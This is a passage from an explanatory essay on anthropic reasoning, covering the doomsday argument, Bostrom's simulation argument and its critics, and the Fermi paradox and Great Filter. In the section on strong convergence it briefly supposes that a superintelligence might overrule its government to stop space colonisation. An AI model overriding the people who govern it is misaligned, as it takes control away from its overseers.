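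The **self-indication assumption** adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to the number of observers. It corresponds to visiting the exhibition without knowing the dates. In the coin case, it makes you two-thirds confident of heads while the room is dark, since heads produces twice as many people. Seeing that your beard is black then brings you back to even odds. The calculation below uses the earlier figures for humanity.

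| Evidence taken into account | Odds, 200 billion to 200 trillion | Probability of the smaller total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence about risks | 5 to 95 | 5% |
| You exist (odds divided by 1,000) | 5 to 95,000 | about 0.005% |
| Your birth rank is near 100 billion (odds multiplied by 1,000) | 5,000 to 95,000 | 5% |

The cancellation is exact for any two finite totals larger than your birth rank. Bostrom traces this objection to a 1992 article by Dennis Dieks, and several others have found it independently.

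### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom rejects self-indication because of what it implies when we don't know our rank. He imagines that by 2100 physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers under the first theory and a trillion trillion trillion under the second. Nothing else favours either theory, and the physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because the second theory, with a trillion times as many observers, is a trillion times more likely.

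Birth rank can't cancel the effect this time, because we know our approximate place among humans but not among all observers in the universe. Even if the experiment favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher should still believe in the larger one at odds of a million to one.

A defender of self-indication can reply that the philosopher is right, for the same reason that the prisoners are right to bet on blue. If there were many universes, half of each kind, only about one observer in a trillion would live in a small one. Bostrom answers that only one of the theories is true. In his view, you are a sample from the observers who actually exist, and the extra people in the larger universe may not exist, so they can't have improved your chances. This is the main point of dispute. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* examines several arguments for self-indication and finds them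 flawed or at best inconclusive, but this does not show that the rule is wrong.

*The Noonday Argument* (2021) calls the doomsday argument a presumptuous philosopher problem in the opposite direction, since it too gives people extreme confidence about far-off places they have never observed. The paper argues that this reasoning can even lead to solipsism, the belief that nobody else exists.

One of Bostrom's own cases is an extreme example of this problem. Joe is the only observer who has ever lived. He builds a quantum device that has a one-in-ten chance of producing a zero, and connects it to a machine that will create ten thousand clones of him if any other digit comes up. Under self-sampling, Joe would be very unlikely to be the first of 10,001 people, so he should be about 99.9% sure of getting a zero. Overruling quantum mechanics in this way seems no more modest than overruling cosmologists.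 Presumptuousness is therefore a problem for both rules, at least in their simple forms, and cannot by itself decide between them.

There is also some doubt about whether self-indication makes humanity safe. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, argues that a preference for more observers in total has no effect on what we should infer about the local number. To see how the two can come apart, compare a universe containing a thousand species of 200 billion members each with one containing a single species of 200 trillion. The totals are equal, so self-indication favours neither. Yet everyone in the first universe is among the first 200 billion of their species, and only one in a thousand is in the second. Finding yourself that early favours the short-lived species by a thousand to one. (This is also why self-indication matters to explanations of why the universe looks empty.)

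Simpson estimates the risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2% a year for the coming century, which adds up to about 18%. Besides birth rank, this estimate requires a prior for how many people there might be and an assumption about how quickly they will be born. The two-universe example depends on a similar choice, since the totals are equal only because the short-lived species are a thousand times as common. If both universes had the same number of species, the cancellation would return.

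### Who belongs in the reference class

Self-sampling gives no answer until we decide which observers to include. Leslie thought this was a minor problem. If you want to know how many red balls are in an urn, you can choose where red ends and orange begins before estimating their number. He suggested that we could likewise count three-armed descendants with godlike intelligence as human, or leave them out, depending on whose survival interests us.

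Bostrom shows that this freedom to choose whom to count produces contradictions. Suppose you are sure that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out at the same time as humanity, and you think there is a 25% chance that this will happen before 2100. The argument gives one probability for that event if you apply it to all humans, and another if you apply it only to humans who know about Crick and Watson. And if you count only people born on or after the day you were born, you are one of the first, so the argument suggests that humanity was likely to end soon after your birth. Leslie replied that a suitably low prior would prevent such absurd results. But the prior is supposed to be your estimate from ordinary evidence, so you can't change it each time you choose a different class.

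The choice makes the greatest difference when the future contains beings unlike us. Leslie thought there was little chance, in the next few centuries, of transferring human thought to machines in a way that would lead people to call the machines human. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that many who had studied the question expected machines with human-level thinking before 2050. In a footnote to his 1997 paper, he had suggested making a separate doomsday prediction for each class of descendants. Such a class could include superhuman computers, if we would not regard being replaced by them as a disaster.

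Suppose the larger total of 200 trillion consists of 200 billion humans followed by 199.8 trillion posthumans. If posthumans belong in your reference class, the probability of the smaller total rises from 5% to 98%, as before. If they do not, the class has 200 billion members under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 5%. The two calculations use the same evidence and prior, and differ only in the reference class.

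Even if the argument works, extinction is only one way for the class to stop growing. Humans may instead turn into something that no longer belongs to it. The argument doesn't show which will happen, what will cause it, or when. If the population shrank to a million people who lived to 80, for example, there would be 12,500 births a year, and the remaining 100 billion people would take eight million years to be born.

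If machines are included as observers, we also need to decide how to count them. Bostrom suggests dividing each observer's life into short stretches, which he calls observer-moments, and sampling from those. If two computers run similar minds and one runs twice as fast, the faster one might produce twice as many observer-moments in an hour.

### Bostrom's solution and later ones

In 1997 Bostrom wrote that he had once believed the doomsday argument was flawed and that he could explain why, but was "not so certain anymore". In *Anthropic Bias* he concluded that it does fail. His solution relies on observer-moments, not on self-indication or any of the usual objections.

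In the coin case, the man with the black beard should compare himself with everyone else in the dark while the room is dark. Once the lights are on and he knows his beard is black, Bostrom argues that he may compare himself only with observer-moments that also know they have a black beard. Every member of that class sees a black beard whether the coin landed heads or tails, so seeing one is no evidence either way, and the probability of tails remains one half. Similarly, we need not compare our present thoughts with those of people in the distant future who have different beliefs and concerns, and perhaps different kinds of brain.

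Bostrom shows that we must compare ourselves with more than the observer-moments that are indistinguishable from our own, although stopping there would be simplest. Suppose you are one of three people, each in a separate room, and two theories about the group are equally likely. On one theory two of the three have black beards, and on the other only one does. If you have a black beard, that should favour the first theory by two to one. But if you compare yourself only with people who have black beards, you learn nothing, because everyone you count has one on both theories. In cosmology, the same mistake would make some theories impossible to test. In a large enough universe, someone somewhere will make almost any observation by a freak accident, so no observation would count against any theory on which the universe is that large.

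The reference class must therefore be wider than the narrowest possible one, but it need not include everybody. Bostrom thinks reasonable people can choose different classes within these limits, just as they can disagree about priors. The doomsday argument is persuasive only to those who choose a very inclusive class, and nobody has to choose one. He considers it stronger against the idea that vast numbers of people much like us will exist than against the idea that humanity will survive in large numbers in some form.

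The weakness of this solution is that if the choice of class is partly subjective, someone who dislikes the conclusion can pick a class that avoids it. Bostrom can say little against this except that the choice should not be arbitrary.

Others have tried to do without a reference class. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) discusses full non-indexical conditioning, a method proposed by the statistician Radford Neal. You take account of everything you know, including all your memories, but do not assume that you are a typical observer. The method uses the probability that somebody with exactly your evidence exists. If human history up to now is the same whether or not we last another million years, that probability is the same too, and Leslie's shift disappears. The paper expresses less confidence that the method also defeats Gott's version, which Neal dismisses for assuming typicality without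 support.

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, develops a version of the Principal Principle that he argues defuses the doomsday argument. The principle is that your credence in an event should usually match its chance when you know that chance. This is attractive in Joe's case, since he knows that the chance of a zero is 10% and it seems perverse for him to believe anything else. Bostrom had already replied, on behalf of self-sampling, that the rule does not apply to Joe because he also knows his own place in history, which objective chances leave out. They disagree about whether that kind of knowledge can override a known chance.

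A related argument may hold even if these replies succeed. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, starts from the premise that, before we consider the evidence, we should think it very unlikely that we are among the most important people who will ever exist. Yet the present seems to be a turning point in human history, so we would be among them if humanity lasted for millions of years. That is a reason to doubt that it will. Mogensen argues that this version avoids the crucial flaw of the original, though he also thinks we are not forced to accept its conclusion. Because it relies on importance instead of birth rank, it requires a judgement about how much our choices matter compared with those of everyone who comes later.

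With no agreed rule for sampling, the 98% in the original example is conditional on accepting self-sampling, counting all future people in the class, and starting from those priors. Someone who gives that combination a 20% chance of being correct, and would otherwise stay at 5%, could take the weighted average, which is about 24%. That is still almost five times the original estimate, and it depends almost entirely on the 20%, which can't be derived from the urns or the birth records.

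## The simulation argument as a limit on combinations of beliefs

Bostrom's simulation argument, like the doomsday argument, asks where we stand among people like ourselves. It needs a weaker sampling rule, though, and it does not give anyone a new probability of extinction. It yields a list of three possibilities and the claim that at least one of them is true. Bostrom published it in 2003 in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*

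An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation that an advanced civilisation might run of its own history, or of a variation on it, in enough detail for the people inside to be conscious. A civilisation is technologically mature, in the loose sense the argument needs, once it has developed the technologies that we can already see are physically feasible, powerful simulations among them. The three possibilities are:

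1. Almost no civilisation at our level of development reaches technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, says that people often accept the argument and say it is obvious which of its three propositions is true, but disagree about which one. He thinks many of them, if not all, are overconfident.

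### Counting simulated people

Let p be the share of civilisations that mature, q the share of mature civilisations that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each of those runs. Suppose that H people live in a typical civilisation before it matures, and that each simulation covers that whole period. For every H unsimulated people there are then, on average, pqN × H simulated ones. The simulated fraction of everyone with experiences like ours is

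f = pqNH / (pqNH + H) = pqN / (pqN + 1).

If p and q are both 0.01, only one civilisation in 10,000 runs any simulations. But if each of those civilisations runs a million, pqN is 100 and f is 100/101, or about 99%.

| p | q | N | pqN | Simulated fraction f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 99.9996% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 50% |
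| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 1% |

To keep f low, p or q has to be tiny. If half of all civilisations matured and those that ran simulations ran a million each, q would have to be below about one in 50 million for f to stay under 1%. In *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom (2009) therefore describes the second possibility as a strong convergence among mature civilisations. A general distaste for simulations would not keep f low if a few civilisations still ran them in large numbers.

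The last row of the table shows that a small N also avoids the conclusion. Bostrom tries to rule this out with an estimate of computing power. *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) repeats the estimate that if a mature civilisation built a computer from one planet's resources, a millionth of its power would be more than enough to reproduce, within a second, everything that humans have ever thought and felt. At full power, the computer could reproduce more than a million such histories a second.

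### The two premises

The simulation argument assumes **substrate independence**, the claim that a mind could run on silicon as well as in a brain if the right processes take place. If computers cannot be conscious, a simulation contains no experiences, however much computing power it uses, and anyone who has experiences can conclude that they are not in one.

The other premise connects the fraction f to what you should believe about yourself. Suppose 60% of people carry a certain stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effect. If you know nothing else relevant, you should be 60% confident that you carry it. Bostrom's **bland principle of indifference** applies the same reasoning to simulations. If a fraction f of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no other information about whether you are, your credence that you are simulated should be f.

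This is a special case of self-sampling. It compares you only with people whose experiences do not tell them which group they belong to, so someone can accept it and still reject the doomsday argument.

Bostrom agrees with the common response that we might be the original civilisation, with all the simulations still to come. But simulated people can't tell which generation they belong to either, so nearly everyone would be wrong if everyone guessed that they came first.

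### What the argument forbids

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who rejects the argument, gives the clearest statement of how it limits a person's credences. As Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, sets it out, your credence that you are simulated must be at least

P(simulated | almost everyone like you is) × (1 − P(possibility 1 or 2)).

The first factor is close to 1 by the indifference principle. So if you are 70% confident that civilisations almost never mature or almost never run simulations, you should be at least about 30% confident that you live in a simulation. If you also gave substrate independence a 50% chance, the minimum would fall to about 15%.

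The constraint is stricter for anyone who is sure they are not simulated. Suppose the probabilities are still 70% and 30%, and that f is 99% if neither of the first two possibilities holds. The chance that simulations are common but you are not in one is then 1% of 30%, or 0.3%. Ruling out that you are simulated leaves only the 70% and the 0.3%, so you should be more than 99% confident that civilisations almost never mature or almost never run ancestor simulations.

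If the argument is right, it is therefore inconsistent to believe both that we are not simulated and that civilisations like ours have a good chance of going on to run many ancestor simulations. Many technology enthusiasts seem to hold both beliefs, and the argument doesn't determine which one they should give up.

People who accept the argument can still divide their credence among the three possibilities in very different ways. According to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom put the simulation hypothesis at around 20% in 2005. In the FAQ, he gives it only a "substantial probability" and avoids a number, partly because it could suggest false precision. He says there is no very strong evidence for or against any of the three possibilities, so each should get a non-negligible share of credence.

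Other arguments can have the same structure, such as Bostrom's example of terraforming, the engineering of a planet to support life. The argument would be that either almost no civilisation becomes able to terraform planets, or almost none that can does so on a large scale, or we almost certainly live on a terraformed planet. But this also assumes that people on a terraformed planet could not detect that it was engineered, and that enough civilisations arose before ours to terraform planets on that scale. We have some evidence about both assumptions, whereas a simulated person's evidence about the past could be fake.

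### Whether indifference is justified

In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson grants that conscious simulated people may come to outnumber humans, but denies that we must therefore think we are probably simulated. He defines a "suman" as someone who either is human and has had a particular, very unusual evening, or is simulated and has not. (His example includes bootleg recordings, baseball on television and a stubbed toe.) If you had that evening and hardly anyone else did, nearly all sumans are simulated, and sumans make up about the same share of the population as simulated people do.

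If 90% of people are simulated, at least 85% are sumans. You don't know whether you are simulated, so you don't know whether you are a suman. Applying indifference to both properties makes you 90% confident that you are simulated and at least 85% confident that you are a suman. These figures add up to at least 175%, so you must be at least 75% confident that you are both. Nobody who had the unusual evening can be both, so you must be at least that confident that you didn't have it, even though you remember it clearly.

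Bostrom needs a reason to apply the principle to being simulated and not to being a suman. It seems natural to say that your evening is relevant to whether you are a suman but not to whether you are simulated. Weatherson replies that if we took "suman" as basic and defined "human" in terms of it, the evening would look relevant to being human. He also argues that having no reason to think your evidence favours either hypothesis is different from having a reason to think it favours neither. On some theories of evidence, for example, your evidence includes the fact that light is striking your eyes, which could not be true of a simulated person, who has no eyes.

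Bostrom responded to both points in *The simulation argument* (Bostrom, 2005). The test he uses against the "we came first" objection also helps here. If everyone defines "suman" by some unusual evening of their own, anyone who bets on being a suman is betting on being human. When everyone makes that bet, 90% of them lose, whereas 90% would win if everyone bet on being simulated. That is a reason to treat being a suman differently from being simulated. It won't persuade someone who thinks that humans have evidence that simulated people lack, because they see no reason for humans to bet as the majority should. Weatherson concludes only that a person who is confident of being human, despite knowing that most similar beings are simulated, need not be irrational.

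### The error in the formula and its repair

The formula for f assumes that civilisations have about the same number of people before maturity, whether or not they later run simulations. Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki found that without this assumption all three possibilities can be false.

Suppose 99 out of 100 civilisations mature, each after 100 billion births, and each then runs a million simulations of its own history. The hundredth never matures but lasts long enough for ten billion trillion births. The formula gives f as 99.9999%, yet only about 0.1% of people are simulated, because nearly everyone lives in the hundredth civilisation.

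One of the two repairs Bostrom and Kulczycki offer is to assume that civilisations that never run many simulations do not have astronomically more people, before maturity, than those that do. They suggest a limit of one million times as many. If simulating civilisations have 100 billion people each before maturity, the others would have to average more than 100 million billion to exceed that limit. That would take 20 billion people at a time for some 100 million years, and a species would probably have died out or matured by then.

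This repair requires a larger N. If p and q are 0.01 and the others are a million times as populous, a million simulations each are no longer enough for most people to be simulated. It would take about a trillion to bring f back to 99%. On Bostrom's estimate of computing power, a planet-sized computer could run that many in under twelve days.

The other repair uses what we know about our place in history. We can rank people by how close their births were to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor. Suppose your rank is one billion. Any history has at most one person with that rank, however many people it contains. The huge civilisation therefore counts for no more than any other, and if simulated histories outnumber real ones, most people with your rank are simulated.

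Some facts about our position could count against our being simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki imagine that civilisations run ancestor simulations within a year of inventing a particular kind of processor, and shut down any simulation whose inhabitants have not done the same within a few years of inventing it. In that case, we would have evidence that we are not in a simulation, because we have had such processors for decades without running ancestor simulations.

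Wehr (2017) tried to write both repaired arguments in formal logic and reports finding serious errors in each. He corrects them, but argues that the results are much less impressive than the originals seemed, because words such as "extremely small" hid how much the arguments depended on particular magnitudes. The table above gives some support to this criticism, since what counts as "close to zero" depends on whether N is a thousand or a trillion.

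### Whether the argument undermines its own evidence

We need good evidence about the physical limits of computation to conclude that N is large. But the indifference principle applies only if we have no good evidence about whether we are simulated. Birch asks how we could meet both conditions, since it is strange to be confident about what a planet-sized computer could do if you can't tell whether you have two real human hands.

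In the FAQ, Bostrom replies that the conclusion follows whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, the third possibility is true. If we are not, we can take our evidence about computers at face value, and the original reasoning shows that one of the three possibilities is probably true.

Birch had considered a similar reply. He accepts that it might establish a four-way claim, with "I am simulated" as an extra option, but he denies that it sets a minimum on anyone's credence in being simulated. He changes the DNA example to show why. Suppose you are told that 60% of people carry the sequence, but the figure you hear is reliable only if you don't carry it. If you are a carrier, the real share could be anything, so the 60% gives you no reason to be at least 60% confident that you carry it. In the same way, we can rely on our evidence that simulations would be plentiful only if we are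 not simulated.

Birch argues that a simulated person could not infer even a lower limit on the outside computer's power from the computers inside the simulation, because the simulators could give one observer the impression of a powerful computer without building one. A simulated person could be sure only that somebody managed to run one simulation.

Birch allows that the argument could work if simulated experience were as good a guide to the limits of computation as real experience. Ancestor simulations might meet that condition, since they copy the simulators' own past and presumably their physics. But a simulated person would have to know that they were in that kind of simulation. Someone who trusts their evidence completely could instead accept the three-way claim about civilisations and regard themselves as one of the rare unsimulated people. That is consistent, but most simulated people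 would believe the same about themselves.

### Even odds, or one in four

Popular accounts often give a much stronger conclusion than Bostrom's. Elon Musk, for example, said there was a one in billions chance that we live in base reality, the one that nobody is simulating. Kipping (2020) points out in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* that this conclusion depends on assuming that the first two possibilities are false.

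He combines those two into a single hypothesis, that nobody runs such simulations, and compares it with the hypothesis that somebody does. He starts with even odds, and since we would find ourselves in some reality either way, the fact that we do leaves the odds unchanged. If there are M simulated realities on the second hypothesis, the chance that we are in one is

½ × M / (M + 1).

With a million simulated realities, the probability that we are simulated is 49.99995%, and it never reaches 50% however many there are. It stays just under half when Kipping accounts for the fact that we have not yet produced such simulations ourselves. If we began to produce them, the first hypothesis would be false, and we would almost certainly be simulated. For instance, if the original civilisation ran 1,000 simulations and each of those ran 1,000 more, 1,001 realities would have produced simulations, and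 only one would be the original.

The answer of about one half comes almost entirely from the even starting odds. Someone who began by giving simulations a 20% chance would end at just under 20%. Splitting Kipping's first hypothesis back into Bostrom's two and treating all three possibilities equally would give one in three. Kipping says even odds may be too generous to the simulation hypothesis because it is far more complex. The self-indication assumption, by contrast, would favour the hypothesis with more observers so heavily that we would again be almost certain to be in a simulation. Kipping's calculation is a good reply to Musk, but it is compatible with Bostrom's argument, which never supplied the starting odds.

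In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers reorganises the argument around "sim blockers", obstacles that would prevent most humanlike beings from being simulated. If there are none, we are probably simulated. Extinction, lack of interest, lack of computing power and the impossibility of conscious machines all count as sim blockers, so substrate independence is no longer a starting assumption. Chalmers puts the probability that we are simulated at roughly 25%. A 50% chance that conscious simulations are possible, and a 50% chance that they become very numerous if they are, would give the same figure.

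Chalmers also defends simulation realism, the view that simulated objects are real objects made of information. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, he argues that, on this view, being unable to rule out a simulation doesn't justify general scepticism about the external world. Simulation realism would also weaken Birch's contrast, since a simulated person who believed they had hands would be right, though they couldn't infer from it how powerful the computers outside the simulation are.

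### The physical cost of a simulation

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza tries to show that simulations of our world are impossible. Starting from the principle that storing and erasing information takes energy, he calculates the minimum energy needed for three simulations. One, of the visible universe down to the smallest scale in physics, would take more energy than the universe contains. Another, of the Earth alone at the same scale, would require converting a whole cluster of stars into energy, and would use about as much energy again at every step.

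His third case is a coarser simulation of Earth, detailed enough to match our experiments. High-energy neutrinos from distant galaxies pass through the planet before the IceCube observatory at the South Pole detects them, so he argues that even the interior needs fine resolution. Setting up this simulation would take only as much energy as the Sun radiates in two minutes. But according to *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a reply to the paper, running it for one simulated second would take geological ages even on a computer made from a black hole.

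The reply, which accompanies a formal commentary by Edge and Brown (2026), accepts most of these calculations but denies that they apply to Bostrom's proposal. His 2003 paper already called a full simulation of the universe obviously infeasible without new physics. An ancestor simulation only needs to give its inhabitants consistent experiences. On this view, the simulators have to produce a plausible reading at a neutrino detector, but don't have to compute the neutrino's path through the Earth. The FAQ adds that they could correct an inconsistency by editing memories or restarting from an earlier point.

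According to the reply, Vazza discusses simulations of experience alone in one paragraph, where he says that keeping many observers' experiments consistent would quickly become as demanding as simulating a planet. Nobody in this exchange has calculated how much computation that would take, but it would have to be enormous to avoid the formula's conclusion. Even if a convincing environment made each simulation take a million times as much computation as Bostrom estimated, one planet-sized computer could still run more than 30 million histories a year.

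Some defenders also say that the simulators' universe may have different physics, so that Vazza's limits would not apply there, and Vazza concedes this. But Bostrom's estimate of N uses our physics too. Anyone who sets our physics aside to answer Vazza has to explain, as Birch demands, why we should still trust it as evidence that simulations take little computing power.

### What follows for future technology

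If the premises hold, it is unlikely that we are an original civilisation of an ordinary kind and that our descendants will run ancestor simulations in large numbers. The argument does not predict when anything will happen, and it does not show that extinction is likely, because the second and third possibilities remain open.

The Technological Completion Conjecture narrows the possibilities a little. If it is true and simulating minds is possible, civilisations fail to gain the ability only by dying out or effectively ceasing development. But the conjecture is about what civilisations become able to do, so it does not count against the second possibility, which is about what they choose to do. In *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (Schwitzgebel, 2011), Bostrom wrote that to judge the second possibility we would have to think about what motives advanced civilisations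 might have for creating simulations.

The third possibility doesn't imply that we will develop advanced technology either. Simulated civilisations that ran their own simulations would use up the simulators' computing power, and the simulators could stop them. Bostrom infers in the FAQ that most civilisations may be simulated ones that never run a genuine simulation, unless the outside universe allows infinite computation.

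New evidence about technology can change the probabilities of the three possibilities. Suppose someone treats them as mutually exclusive and gives each a probability of one third, and then humanity comes close to technological maturity with no serious danger in sight. If that was one-tenth as likely under the first possibility as under either of the others, the probability of the first falls to about 5% and the others rise to nearly 48% each. Evidence that humanity is likely to survive would therefore also be evidence that we are simulated.

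## What an apparently empty universe says about our prospects

The simulation argument's first possibility, that almost no civilisation at our level reaches technological maturity, would also help to explain why we have never found another civilisation. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars, so even if each had only a small chance of producing a civilisation, many should have arisen, and the oldest should have had ample time to spread.

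Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, estimates how quickly an alien civilization could spread across the galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years wide. Spacecraft that copied themselves on arrival, known as von Neumann probes, could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or about twenty million years at a hundredth. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so a species on one of them could have failed many times and still have arrived here long ago.

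In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) used this puzzle to argue about our future. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that visibly expands through space: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and the expansion itself. As far as we can see, nothing else has completed them all, so at least one step must be extremely improbable. The Great Filter is his name for whatever makes the path so hard to complete.

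Our prospects depend on how much of the filter is behind us. Since we see no civilisation expanding anywhere, the easier the past steps were, the harder the remaining ones must be. In 1997 Bostrom cited estimates of 10^10 habitable planets in our galaxy and 10^20 in the visible universe. If one habitable planet in a million produces a civilisation like ours, there would be about 10^14 of them, and the chance that any one of them goes on to expand can't be much more than one in 10^14. If only one planet in 10^20 gets as far as we have, we may be the only ones, and the lack of visible expansion is compatible with excellent prospects for us.

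Hanson thought that most of the filter was probably in biological evolution. He pointed out that eleven steps with odds of one in a hundred each would be enough, since their combined odds are one in 10^22, and the observable universe has roughly 10^22 stars. But one of his eleven steps is humanity avoiding self-destruction, so even with the filter spread equally across the steps, we would have only a 1% chance of doing so.

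A future filter need not kill us. Hanson also considered that travel between the stars might be effectively impossible, even for machines. In that case we could survive for a very long time but would never get far from the Sun.

### Looking for the improbable step

Life's origin on Earth does not show that life arises easily, since every observer comes from a planet where it did. Bostrom therefore looks for candidates for the filter among steps that happened only once in Earth's history, which excludes sight, flight and photosynthesis, and that took a long time even after the conditions for them were in place. The origin of life may qualify, and so may the change from simple cells to complex ones with a nucleus, which took about 1.8 billion years.

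A long delay before an evolutionary step suggests that the step was hard, but not how hard. Hanson imagines a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so the person will almost certainly fail. In the rare cases of success, the fourth and fifth locks each take about 0.24 hours on average, although the fifth is ten times as hard, and about 0.24 hours are left at the end. Similarly, if evolution on Earth had to complete several very hard steps before the planet became uninhabitable, those steps would all have taken about equally long.

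A short delay is more informative. In 1997 Bostrom argued that the step from humanoid apes to civilised humans must have been fairly easy because it took only about two million years. Hanson estimates that a typical hard step takes 300 million years, and such a step would finish within two million years less than 1% of the time. This reasoning applies only to steps that work by trial and error, because a step that succeeds either at once or never could be both quick and improbable.

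### Why Bostrom hopes Mars is sterile

Finding that life arose independently on Mars would suggest that life is common. That would rule out the origin of life as the main filter and make later steps, including those we still face, more likely to be the filter. Bostrom therefore hopes that we find only dead rock. Bacteria would be bad news, and a vertebrate fossil would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover".

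Suppose there are only two hypotheses, and you give a 90% chance that life almost never begins and a 10% chance that the filter is ahead of us. Suppose also that the chance of independent life on Mars is one in a million under the first hypothesis and one in ten under the second. Discovering such life would multiply the odds of a future filter by 100,000 and raise its probability from 10% to 99.99%.

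That result is far too strong because the calculation omits the steps between bacteria and us. Suppose instead that you give 45% to a rare origin of life, 45% to a very hard step between simple life and humanity, and 10% to a future filter, and that the chance of finding the fossil is one in a thousand if the filter is ahead and one in a million otherwise.

| Discovery on Mars | Rare origin of life | Hard step between microbes and us | Filter ahead |
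|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| No life has ever existed there | 48% | 43% | 9.5% |
| Independent microbes | almost 0% | 82% | 18% |
| Independent vertebrates | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |

On these figures, finding microbes on Mars would nearly double the probability of a future filter but still leave it below one in five. Finding Mars sterile would hardly lower the probability, because a lifeless planet is unsurprising even if life is fairly common.

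Bostrom's 1997 paper discussed a Martian meteorite in which NASA had announced traces of life, though later analyses suggested that the traces might not be biological. The most promising evidence now comes from a mudstone that the Perseverance rover sampled in 2024. Hurowitz and colleagues (2025) reported in *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* that it contains organic carbon and tiny spots rich in iron phosphate and iron sulphide. Microbes produce such minerals on Earth, but chemistry without life can produce them too, so the team called the find a potential biosignature and asked for tests in laboratories on Earth. The sample is still on Mars, and the budget the US Congress passed in January 2026 did not fund the existing programme to bring it back.

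Even confirmed life on Mars would matter to the argument only if it began separately from life on Earth. If microbes had travelled between the two planets on meteorites, Hanson notes, we would learn little about how easily life starts. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Martian microbes were related to life on Earth would move to about 14% in the example above, not 18%.

### Universal disaster or universal restraint

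Most familiar dangers are not reliable enough to be the Great Filter. If a million civilisations in our galaxy had reached our stage and 99% had destroyed themselves, 10,000 would remain. For there to be at least even odds that none got through, each one's chance of success would have to be below about one in 1.4 million. Bostrom therefore excludes asteroids and supervolcanoes, since some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. He also excludes collapses like that of the Roman Empire, because a delay of a few thousand years makes no difference over billions of years.

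He thinks the most likely future filter is a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always leads to disaster. The Technological Completion Conjecture would explain why nearly all of them discover it. In 1997 his example was advanced nanotechnology, which would make von Neumann probes possible but might destroy practically any civilisation that invented it. Hostile superintelligence, on his 2008 list of existential risks, is a less natural candidate, because a machine that destroyed its makers could itself spread through space, and we would have the same reason to expect to see it.

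Hanson suggests that evidence of a future filter should make us more careful with ecosystems and dangerous physics experiments, and more willing to build refuges where some people could survive a disaster. These may be sensible precautions, but other civilisations would probably have thought of them too. If nearly all those civilisations failed anyway, we would need a reason to expect the same measures to work for us.

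In 1997 Bostrom offered a rival explanation, the strong convergence hypothesis, under which all sufficiently advanced cultures come to make the same choices. The convergence would have to be complete, because a single faction in one of billions of civilisations could launch a probe. That seems incredible at first, but the technologies needed for colonisation might arrive together with others that transform how societies make decisions. If there were a sound reason not to colonise space, every superintelligence might discover it and either persuade its government or overrule it. A superintelligence that arrived late could still send faster ships to overtake the first colonists. Direct control over people's motives, through drugs or implants, might also make civilisations more alike.

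If nearly all advanced civilisations converged on not expanding, that would explain the silence without requiring them to die out. Hanson is sceptical because life can spread without wanting to, as crabgrass does, and groups that spread come to outnumber those that don't. Preventing this would require control over reproduction, local economic growth and even ideas throughout a civilisation. *The Future of Humanity* allows for that kind of control under a singleton, but almost every civilisation would have to establish one and use it to prevent expansion.

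Other civilisations may also be absent because exponential expansion is unsustainable, as *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) argues. But a civilisation could fill a galaxy without expanding exponentially for long. Even if it took a thousand times as long as Bostrom's faster probes, it would need only about two billion years.

### Why the silence may not be surprising

All these explanations assume that we should have expected company. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this expectation comes from a mistake in handling uncertainty. The mistake is common in work with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy as

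N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L.

In the Drake equation, R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the average number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation remains detectable. People usually choose one best guess for each factor and multiply them.

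Sandberg and colleagues show the problem with this in a toy example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces intelligent life, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1. Multiplying nine of these gives one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations. If the chance were known to be one in a billion, the probability of an empty galaxy would be about 4 in 10^44. But when they drew the nine factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of cases.

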